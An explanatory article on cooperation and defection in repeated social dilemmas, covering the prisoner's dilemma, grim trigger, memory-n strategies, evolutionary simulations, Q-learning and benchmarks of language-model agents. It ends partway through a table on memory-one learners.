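# Cooperation and defection among AI agents in repeated social dilemmas: the effects of memory and of available options

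## What is a repeated social dilemma, and when is cooperation rational in it?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. Overfishing and price wars are examples. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the choices of all. When the same players face the same dilemma for many rounds, the game is called iterated (or repeated), and players can base their choices on what happened earlier. Much of the research on how self-interested parties come to cooperate relies on that possibility.

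Computer scientists study these games because AI agents, meaning programs that choose actions to achieve a goal, increasingly interact with one another. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) worry that the joint result may be bad for everybody even if each agent pursues a goal its owner approves of. They recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major part.

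### A single round

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the name and the story to explain it to psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing is defecting.

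Researchers replace the prison sentences with points. The numbers below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models into social dilemmas. All later prisoner's dilemma calculations use these numbers. Each cell lists your points first, then the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
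| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a traditional name and letter. A lone defector gets the temptation, T = 3. Two cooperators each get the reward, R = 2, and two defectors each get the punishment, P = 1. A lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Any two-player game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. With these particular numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

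If the other player cooperates, you get 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. You get more by defecting in both cases, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, regardless of the other player's character or intelligence. If the other player reasons the same way, you both defect and get 1 each, though you would each have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

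For repeated play, theorists usually add another condition, R ≥ (T + S)/2. It ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Here, turn-taking earns each player an average of 1.5 a round, and steady cooperation earns 2.

### Many rounds, with and without a known end

Repetition lets players punish a defection in later rounds, but in theory this is not enough to make cooperation rational if both players know which round is the last. In the last round of a ten-round game, no later punishment is possible, so the single-round argument applies and both players defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning works back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes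 the "perverse unimportance of repetition", known as the Chainstore Paradox.

People do not reliably behave this way. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. Backward induction assumes that both players reason perfectly, that each expects the other to do so, that each expects the other to expect this, and so on.

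The argument depends on players knowing which round is last, so theorists make the end uncertain. After every round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability, δ (delta), which gives an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tell their language models that δ is 0.8, which means five rounds on average. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, use 0.99, which would mean 100 rounds on average without their cap of 500. Some authors instead use a discount factor, by which a player values later points less than present ones, but the arithmetic is the same. Experimenters also don't have to end games at random. Tewolde and colleagues run exactly 15 rounds and weight each round's points by the probability that the game would have reached it, so that games that happen to run long don't dominate the results.

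How large must δ be before cooperation makes sense? The usual way to find out is to suppose that both players use *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. If you keep cooperating with such a player, you can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If you defect now, you collect the temptation once and the punishment in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

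Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change the comparison, because a player faces the same possible future payoffs in every round as long as both have cooperated so far.

| δ | Expected rounds | Points from cooperating throughout | Points from defecting now |
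|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 102 |

So under the settings used in both experiments, a player facing grim trigger loses heavily by defecting. The payoffs do not justify a language model defecting there against a partner who would have kept cooperating.

This threat is credible, meaning that the injured player would carry it out. Conitzer and Oesterheld define grim trigger so that a defection by *either* player sets it off. After that, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and the best reply to endless defection is to defect. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that neither player would want to depart from the plan at any point in the game, including points the plan would never lead to.

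*Tit-for-tat* is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so one defection brings one defection in return. With the present payoffs, it deters defection from the same threshold, δ = 1/2. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two tit-for-tat players are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a player can do better by not carrying out the threat to retaliate. Suppose δ is 0.8 and your partner has just defected. If you retaliate, your partner cooperates in that round, copying your earlier cooperation. The two of you then keep alternating, which gives you 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 8.3 points. If you cooperate instead, both of you go back to cooperating, which is worth 10. A single accidental defection sets off the same alternation, so theorists have designed more forgiving variants for games with errors.

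### What the folk theorem allows

Grim trigger makes cooperation a rational course, but not the only one. According to the folk theorem (really a family of theorems), players can sustain nearly any pattern of average payoffs in equilibrium if the future matters enough to them. The game must be able to produce those payoffs, and no player may get less than she could guarantee herself if everyone else worked against her. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point a round, because a player who always defects never gets less.

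Many outcomes give both players more than the floor of 1 point per round. Steady cooperation gives each player 2. In a more lopsided arrangement, one player cooperates in every round and the other defects in every third round. The exploiter then averages 7/3 points and the victim 4/3, which the victim accepts because the alternative is 1. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium for any value of δ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar result for their own experiments. If every player prefers an outcome to an equilibrium of the single-round game, its payoffs can be achieved in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is high enough. They add that universal, unconditional defection remains an equilibrium.

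For a large enough δ, cooperation is rational for a player who expects the other to reward it and punish defection, but not for one who expects the other to defect regardless. The payoffs do not determine which expectation a player should hold. *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues for this sort of reason that neither infinite repetition nor an uncertain end is a satisfactory escape from the Chainstore Paradox. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this as a problem of equilibrium selection. They also have doubts about relying on repetition because some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and because cooperation may be brittle where it does exist. They cite a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear of each other's defections. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all the players to none.

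Because theory permits so many outcomes, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies by playing them against each other. Around 1980, he invited game theorists to submit strategies as computer programs and ran every program against every other in a prisoner's dilemma of 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest program, entered by Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod published his analysis and held a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any one match, but it won by drawing steady cooperation out of many partners. Most of the other high scorers were also what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. In an "ecological" version, he let each strategy's share of the population grow or shrink with its score, and the exploitative programs declined once they had driven out the programs they could easily exploit.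 How well a strategy does depends on which others it plays, however. Axelrod worked out that a more patient rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it did worse than tit-for-tat in the second because some of the new entrants exploited its patience. His 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* made the method famous, and experiments with AI agents still follow its outline, in which researchers choose the agents, have them play many rounds, and count how often they cooperate.

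### Three other dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, two moves and symmetric payoffs. To test whether a finding depends on those features, experimenters use other games. Tewolde and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use the prisoner's dilemma and the same three other games. The payoffs given here come from *CoopEval*.

In the **public goods game**, each of three players holds 1 point and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally, including anyone who put nothing in. Each contributed point therefore returns half a point to the contributor and one and a half points to the group. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A lone free-rider, who keeps her point while the other two contribute, ends with 2. Punishing a free-rider is also difficult, because a player who withholds her own contribution hurts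 the third player, who did nothing wrong.

The **trust game** gives the players different roles. An investor has already entrusted $1 to a partner and must decide whether to add another $4. The partner's business multiplies whatever it receives by four, and the partner, choosing at the same time as the investor, either splits the proceeds equally or keeps them. If the investor adds the $4 and the partner splits, each gets $10. If she adds it and the partner keeps the proceeds, she gets nothing and the partner gets $20. If she holds back and the partner keeps the proceeds, each ends with $4. Defection is a dominant strategy only for the partner. The investor would invest if she could count on the split, but she holds back because she can foresee that a self-interested partner will keep the proceeds.

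The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the **traveler's dilemma** in 1994. *CoopEval* presents it as a price war in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Both would be content at $5, but a seller who expects the other to name $5 does better by naming $4, which earns $6. A seller who expects $4 does better by naming $3. The same reasoning continues until both name $2, which is the only equilibrium.

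Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same game with AI agents. Two agents jointly provide a service whose quality equals that of the worse contribution. Each agent cares almost entirely about the quality of the service, but slightly prefers to contribute lower quality than the other. With quality levels from 0 to 7, the only equilibrium is for both to contribute 0, even though each agent's goal is almost the same as our goal of a high-quality service. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect common learning algorithms, which consider only the learner's own payoff, to reach this equilibrium when the game has a single round.

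The grim-trigger calculation also applies to all of these. It requires only the payoff from universal cooperation, the most a single defector can earn in one round, and the payoff from universal defection.

| Game | All cooperate | Best one-round defection | All defect | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trust game (the partner) | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |
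| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |

The trust game has the highest threshold because the partner can take so much in a single round. As long as the partner shares, the investor has no incentive to hold back, since she would get $6 instead of $10. A continuation probability of 0.8 is above every threshold in the table.

### What "memory" means for different agents

A player who cannot tell that a defection took place cannot deter defection by threatening to retaliate. Cooperation in a repeated game therefore relies on some memory of earlier rounds, and what counts as memory depends on how the agent works.

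**Evolved strategies** descend from Axelrod's programs. Each is a fixed rule, and rules that score well multiply in a simulated population while the others die out, often with random mutations that add new rules. A rule's memory is the set of inputs it takes. Tit-for-tat's only input is the other player's last move. A *memory-one strategy* can use both players' moves from the last round, so apart from its opening move, four numbers describe it completely: the chance of cooperating after both cooperated, after only the other player defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. For tit-for-tat, these numbers are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

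**Reinforcement learners** start without a strategy and change their behaviour by trial and error to raise their reward. Before each move the learner observes a *state*, and its designer decides what the state contains. A state that holds both players' last moves gives the learner a memory of one round. Longer memory gives a simple learner much more to learn, because each round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes. Remembering one round produces four states, two rounds sixteen and three rounds sixty-four, and the learner has to learn from experience what to do in each.

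**Language-model agents** are large language models that read the rules and the record of play as text and reply with a move, often after writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought). Their memory of the game is whatever part of the record the experimenter includes in the prompt. The number of past rounds an agent can see is its *history length*. Tewolde and colleagues show the last three rounds in their main experiments, and Liu and colleagues vary the number from none to 80. A language model can play almost any game that can be described in words, whereas Tewolde and colleagues note that rule-based agents and reinforcement learners need a purpose-built design for each new set of rules. Tit-for-tat's response to a defection is fixed by definition, but researchers have to run experiments to learn how a language model will respond to the record.

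All of this is memory within a game, which is easy to confuse with learning across games. Among evolved strategies, learning happens in the population, where each rule stays fixed but the mix of rules changes. A reinforcement learner stores what it learns in its policy, the mapping from states to moves that training adjusts. Even a learner whose state is empty can therefore become uncooperative after a few hundred bad rounds, although it remembers none of them. A language model usually carries nothing over between games. It may react to all 80 rounds in its prompt, then start the next game with no record of them. Both teams add learning from outside the model. Liu and colleagues train one of their models further on selected examples of reasoning, and Tewolde and colleagues simulate a population in which users move to the models that earn more.

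History length, which is how many past rounds an agent can see, is also independent of δ, which is how much the future matters. Cooperation between self-interested players requires both some memory and some weight on the future. If δ = 0.99 but the history length is zero and the players have no other trace of the past, neither can respond to what the other did. A player's move then has no effect on later rounds, so defection dominates in every round, as it does in a one-shot game.

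## How much memory does a good strategy need in theory?

Grim trigger requires memory of only the last round, even though a single defection changes everything that follows. Once a player using it has begun to defect, her own last move is always a defection, which is reason enough to defect again. Tit-for-tat also uses only the last round. So if nobody makes a mistake, two players need only one round of memory to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Longer memory becomes useful mainly because players do make mistakes, and because a strategy has to survive in a population where other strategies keep appearing.

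### Strategies as lists of probabilities

Each row of the table below lists the four probabilities that make up a memory-one strategy. In the column headings, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the other player's, so column CD gives the chance that a player cooperates after she cooperated and the other player defected.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
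| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rule made up only of 0s and 1s is deterministic, and a rule with any number in between is stochastic.

A strategy that remembers n rounds needs a probability of cooperating for each of 4ⁿ possible histories. A deterministic strategy either cooperates or defects after each history, so there are 2^(4ⁿ) such strategies. There are 16 with one round of memory, 65,536 with two, and about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ with three (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017, *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*), which is far more than a simulation can explore. Most of what theorists know about long memory therefore comes from proofs, random samples of strategies, or small families of strategies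 that researchers had a reason to study.

### What one mistake does

Suppose you and your partner use the same strategy and have been cooperating, and then you defect by accident. The table shows the next four rounds, with your move listed first. The last column gives the total points the two of you lose compared with steady cooperation.

| Both players use | Mistake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Joint loss |
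|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 2 a round, for ever |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 1 a round, for ever |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 3 in all |
| All-or-none, two rounds | DC | DD | DD | CC | CC | 5 in all |

The tit-for-tat players fall into the alternation described earlier and average 1.5 points a round. A second accident can end the alternation by turning a defection into cooperation, but it can also leave both players defecting. If accidents keep happening, however rarely, the pair spends a quarter of a very long game in each of the four outcomes and still averages 1.5 points a round.

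**Generous tit-for-tat** differs only in that the player forgives a defection with probability g. After an accident, the feud continues only until someone forgives. With g = 1/2, it costs the two players 2 points together on average. But if g is too high, the other player can profit from the generosity. Someone who always defects gets the temptation whenever you forgive and the punishment otherwise, an average of gT + (1 − g)P. To deter her, this must not exceed R. Someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R now and risks, with probability 1 − g, getting S instead of R in the next round. Putting the two conditions together, the most you can safely forgive is

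g = min{ (R − P)/(T − P), 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) }.

With these payoffs, both terms equal 1/2 when δ is close to 1. At δ = 0.8, the limit falls to 3/8 because the game may end before the retaliation comes.

**Win-stay-lose-shift** repeats the last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). If both players use it and you defect by accident, you get 3 points and defect again, while your partner gets 0 and switches to defection. You then both get 1 point and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake.

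A deliberate defector who follows the same sequence collects T and then P, where cooperation would have given her R twice. The strategy deters her only if R + δR ≥ T + δP, which for δ near 1 becomes 2R ≥ T + P. Here both sides of the second inequality equal 4, so the defector comes out slightly ahead for any δ below 1. The same holds for the payoffs most common in the literature (5, 3, 1 and 0).

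One more round of memory removes the difficulty. Hilbe and colleagues looked for strategies with three properties: players using them keep cooperating once they cooperate, find their way back after errors, and answer a defection with at least k rounds of defection. They proved that all such strategies amount to one family, which they call *all-or-none*. The player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did. Win-stay-lose-shift is the case k = 1. A defector gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of the k rounds of punishment, so with δ near 1 the strategy is stable if

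k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

Here the right-hand side is 1, so the two-round version (k = 2) deters defection whenever δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62.

Generous tit-for-tat needs only one round of memory, and Hilbe and colleagues grant that it resists defectors as well as all-or-none strategies do. Its weakness, they argue, is that unconditional cooperators do at least as well as anyone in a population of generous players, so their numbers can grow. Once there are enough of them, defectors invade. All-or-none players keep unconditional cooperators from spreading, because an all-or-none player who defects against one by accident profits and goes on defecting.

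They then checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two rules, with a 1% chance of error on each move. Eleven rules were cooperative and stable, and all were equivalents or delayed versions of all-or-none. The search also found 15 stable rules that lead to mutual defection, so longer memory also adds stable ways to defect. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used "massive supercomputing" to find a tiny fraction of deterministic memory-three rules that cooperate with their own kind yet never let an opponent outscore them.

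### Extortion, and whether extra memory helps against it

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one player can also choose her four probabilities to impose a fixed linear relation between her own average payoff and her opponent's, whatever the opponent does. They called these *zero-determinant strategies* because their proof sets a determinant to zero.

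A shorter argument starts from the fact that, over a long game, X's frequency of cooperation is the same whether you count from round one or round two. So if we take X's probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, and subtract 1 where she cooperated in that outcome, the four differences must average zero when weighted by how often the outcomes occur. If X chooses her probabilities so that these differences are proportional to some combination of the players' payoffs, that combination must also average zero.

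For extortion, the combination is (X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P), where χ is the extortion factor. X's gain over the punishment payoff is then χ times Y's. With the present payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy is (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0), a kind of tit-for-tat that reciprocates cooperation with probability only 5/7.

| Y cooperates | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.64 | 1.21 |
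| Always | 2.29 | 1.43 |

When Y cooperates more, his payoff rises, and X's rises three times as much. In a numerical experiment with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor χ of 5, Press and Dyson let Y improve his strategy in small steps. In all ten runs they plotted, X reached her maximum payoff of 3.94, and Y ended with about 1.59. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1, which gives both players equal average payoffs. X can also set Y's average payoff to any value between P and R, but she cannot set her own.

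Press and Dyson prove that Y can't escape by remembering more rounds than X. Suppose Y bases his moves on the last thousand rounds and X bases hers on only the last one. Because X ignores everything older, the average payoffs depend only on how often Y cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Y would get the same average payoff from a memory-one strategy that used those four frequencies as its probabilities of cooperating.

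Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained within months of the paper's publication that he was tired of seeing it hyped and, in his view, misinterpreted. The theorem about memory concerns one given opponent whose strategy stays fixed. Against a different X, Y's thousand-round strategy would reduce to four different frequencies, so in a mixed population it can do what no single memory-one strategy does. The theorem also does not apply to a pair in which both players remember two rounds, such as two all-or-none players.

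Extortion depends on X keeping her strategy fixed. If Y realises that X could change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, though this lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A population of extortioners does badly. If each of two players insists on three times the other's surplus, neither can have any surplus, and both get 1. Players who use win-stay-lose-shift get close to 2 from each other when errors are rare.

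When both players adapt, the one with the longer memory can be at a disadvantage. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, studied players who choose from different sets of strategies and so use different amounts of memory. Players with the more complex set often did worse than those with the simpler one, yet everyone did best when all used the complex set, which made the choice of how much to remember a social dilemma too.

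### When evolution favours longer memory

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises strategies that respond to the opponent's last n moves, never defect first, and sustain full cooperation in equilibrium even if the opponent has a longer memory. The existence of such strategies does not guarantee that a population will reach them through mutation and imitation, or keep them once it does.

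Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, asked how likely a randomly drawn cooperative strategy is to withstand every possible non-cooperative mutant. In two-player games, longer memory raised that chance relative to the chance that a randomly drawn defecting strategy withstands every mutant. They explain that a longer memory lets players catch and punish someone who deviates only rarely. This punishment hurts an occasional defector in a cooperative population, but it makes no difference to an occasional cooperator in a population of defectors, because they would defect against her anyway.

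Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve. Ten simulated players started with one round of memory and a game in which the gain from cooperation was small (a contribution cost 1 and produced 1.2, shared equally). In pairwise games, defectors dominated at first. Then memory lengthened, cooperators replaced the defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played one large game together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection remained more common than cooperation. Longer memory spread because it made players better at invading strategies that could not resist every mutant, though it gave no direct advantage against an established strategy that could. When they attached a cost to memory, an intermediate length evolved in small games.

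Hilbe and colleagues compared populations of 100 players who could remember either one or two rounds. They varied the ratio b/c, where c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. The ratio is 2 for the payoffs used here. With two rounds of memory, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5, the point at which the two-round all-or-none strategy becomes stable. With one round of memory, substantial cooperation required a ratio above 2. Although the simulation drew new strategies at random, the ones that lasted longest resembled all-or-none in both cases.

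What players remember mattered as much as how far back they remember. When Hilbe and colleagues let players recall only how often each side had cooperated in the last few rounds, and not when, more memory no longer raised cooperation substantially. Glynatsi and colleagues found in their simulations that longer memory tends to promote cooperation, most strongly when players use the exact sequence of moves. These results are in tension with those of Stewart and Plotkin, whose players also remembered only counts but still gained from longer memory. The models differ in population size and how memory changes, among other things, and it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

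The newest result weakens the case that strategies for prisoner's dilemmas need to remember more than one round. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated larger populations with more frequent mutation than most earlier studies used. With 100 players and rare mutations, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, stochastic memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. He argues that cooperation usually collapses because reciprocators drift towards excessive leniency, and that frequent mutation in a large population maintains enough variety to slow this drift. In a small population, frequent mutation shortens cooperative periods.

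Randomness partly substituted for memory. When Nowak restricted players to the 16 deterministic memory-one rules (plus a little noise), they no longer reached the maximum in prisoner's dilemmas. Players using the 65,536 deterministic memory-two rules reached it in every game. Even stochastic memory-one strategies usually failed to reach the maximum in the snowdrift game, where a player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. In many versions of that game, players earn most by alternating, but memory-one populations tended to get stuck with one player exploiting the other for long stretches. Populations with two rounds of memory escaped this pattern.

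### When longer memory makes cooperation worse

A simple case shows how the effect can reverse. Suppose both players cooperate only if the other cooperated in each of the last m rounds. With m = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and after one accidental defection the players alternate defecting forever, each averaging 1.5 points a round. With m = 2 the same accident leads to permanent mutual defection, at 1 point a round each. If you defect by accident, your partner defects in the next two rounds. You respond to her first defection in the same round as she makes her second, and from then on each of you always has a defection from the last two rounds to punish. If both players instead use their two rounds of memory to defect only after two defections in a row, neither responds to the accident and both go back to earning 2 points a round.

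A longer record gives an unforgiving player more to punish, but it also gives a patient player more evidence that a defection was a lapse. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, which uses language models as agents, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) sort earlier studies of memory into three groups. In the first, which includes work by Stewart and Plotkin and by Hilbe and colleagues, memory supports cooperation. In the second, longer memory traps players in cycles of punishment, or cooperation peaks at an intermediate memory length. This group includes a 2012 evolutionary model by Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, which Hishiki and colleagues associate with a "punishment trap", and a 2021 experimental study by Ma and colleagues. In the third, the direction of the effect depends on the temptation to defect, the type of dilemma and the structure of the population. Hishiki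 and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet offered a unified explanation.

Some of the disagreement comes from the modellers' assumptions, including the size of the temptation, which interacts with the error rate. In the exhaustive search by Hilbe and colleagues, with errors on 1% of moves, the two-round all-or-none strategy was stable from a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.53, and win-stay-lose-shift from about 2.04. Between those values, one round of memory is not enough for a stable deterministic rule. Above 2.04, the shorter memory does slightly better. Two win-stay-lose-shift players cooperate about 97% of the time, compared with about 95% for two all-or-none players, because each error leads to an extra round of punishment under the all-or-none rule. The present payoffs have a ratio of 2, just below the higher threshold.

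*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that the error rate determines whether cooperation gains more from rules that use both players' last moves or from rules that use only the opponent's. It also finds that longer memory helps when games are long but does little when the continuation probability is low. Games with a low continuation probability are likely to end after two or three rounds, so players have little history to remember.

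Besides the effect of group size that Stewart and Plotkin found, population size and the benefit of cooperation influence how much memory evolves. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, allowed strategies with memories of up to three rounds. When the population or the benefit was small, players evolved shorter memories than chance alone would produce, and most were rivals, who avoid earning less than their opponents. When both were large, longer memories evolved. Dividing the population into groups changed the outcome, though more cooperation still went with longer memory. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that evolving populations switch between mostly cooperative and mostly defecting play as memory, the mutation rate, and the rate at which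 new players replace old ones vary.

Strategies with long memories have done fairly well in tournaments among ready-made strategies, but they have not clearly won. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran evolutionary contests between all pairs of 164 strategies, and players with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player matches. Some of the strategies the team trained for these contests learned to recognise their own kind by an opening "handshake" of moves, which requires memory of more than the last round. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a learned memory-two strategy that beats a wide range of others. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, entered 195 strategies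 in thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in all of them.

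## Do reinforcement learners discover cooperation, and does memory decide it?

A reinforcement learner has to discover a reciprocal strategy such as tit-for-tat for itself, and it can do so only if its state includes at least the last round. But learners with enough memory for reciprocity have still often ended up defecting against each other, so cooperation also depends a good deal on how they learn and whom they learn with.

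### How a Q-learner values its moves

Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that dates from 1989. The learner keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each move. The entry Q(s, a) is its estimate of the points it will collect from now on if it makes move a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. A discount factor γ (gamma) reduces the value of later points, just as δ did in the earlier calculations. After every round, the learner corrects the entry it has just used:

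new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here r is the round's payoff, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose α is 0.2, γ is 0.8, and the learner values defection in its current state at 5. It defects, gets 3 points, and moves to a state where it values the better move at 4. The new evidence is 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, so the estimate rises from 5 to 5.24.

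The learner must also try moves that look worse, because otherwise it would never find out that it had underrated them. An *ε-greedy* learner usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. A *Boltzmann* learner tries the move with the lower estimate less often when the gap between the two estimates is larger.

### Learners that remember nothing

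If the state is empty, the table has only one row. The next state is then always the same, so the term for future points is equal for both moves and cannot favour either.

Such a learner comes to favor defection even against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so if the learner cooperates in a share p of rounds, its partner does too. With the payoffs used throughout (3, 2, 1 and 0), cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defection therefore appears better by exactly 1 point at every value of p. The learner earns less as it defects more, but its table does not link the loss to its own earlier moves.

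In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired memoryless Q-learners with each other, and both always learned to defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for players who cannot respond to the past, but Waltman and Kaymak (2006) showed in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that such learners do not inevitably end up there. Waltman and Kaymak wanted to explain how simulated firms they had seen learned to restrain competition without any explicit agreement.

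They simplified the problem by setting α to 1, so each move's estimated value is the last payoff it produced. Suppose two such learners, A and B, have been cooperating and value cooperation at 2 and defection at 1. Then A tries defecting once.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's estimates for C and D | B's estimates for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (experiment) | C | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
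| 2 | D | D | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| 4 | D | D | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

A single experiment with defection ends cooperation, and after four rounds both learners prefer to defect. They can return to cooperation only if both try it in the same round, because a learner that cooperates alone gets 0, which reinforces its preference for defection.

For ε-greedy learners, who experiment equally often whatever the estimates, two simultaneous experiments are always much rarer than one, and Waltman and Kaymak proved that these learners end in defection for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Boltzmann learners are different. While they cooperate, the gap that discourages an experiment is R − P. While they defect, it is P − S, and two learners must overcome it at once. As experiments become very rare, Boltzmann learners therefore settle on cooperation if

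R − P > 2(P − S)

and on defection if the inequality is reversed. With the present payoffs, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so they defect. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the left side is 8 and the right side is still 2.

Waltman and Kaymak also ran games of 500,000 rounds with lower learning rates and with experimentation that gradually faded out. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, Boltzmann learners were cooperating at the end of at least 48 of 50 games at every learning rate. The ε-greedy learners did so in none of the 50 games when the learning rate α was 1, as the proof predicts, but in 48 when α was 0.05. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, neither type of learner cooperated at any setting.

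The cooperating pairs keep cooperating because of how they experiment and update, not because they have discovered reciprocity. Either learner would earn more by always defecting if the other's behaviour stayed the same, so their cooperation is not an equilibrium.

### What one remembered round adds

Now suppose the learner's state is the pair of moves from the last round, and the learner plays against tit-for-tat with γ = 0.8. The table below gives the values its estimates should approach. The first letter of each state is the learner's own last move.

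| Last round | Tit-for-tat's next move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 | 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4 |
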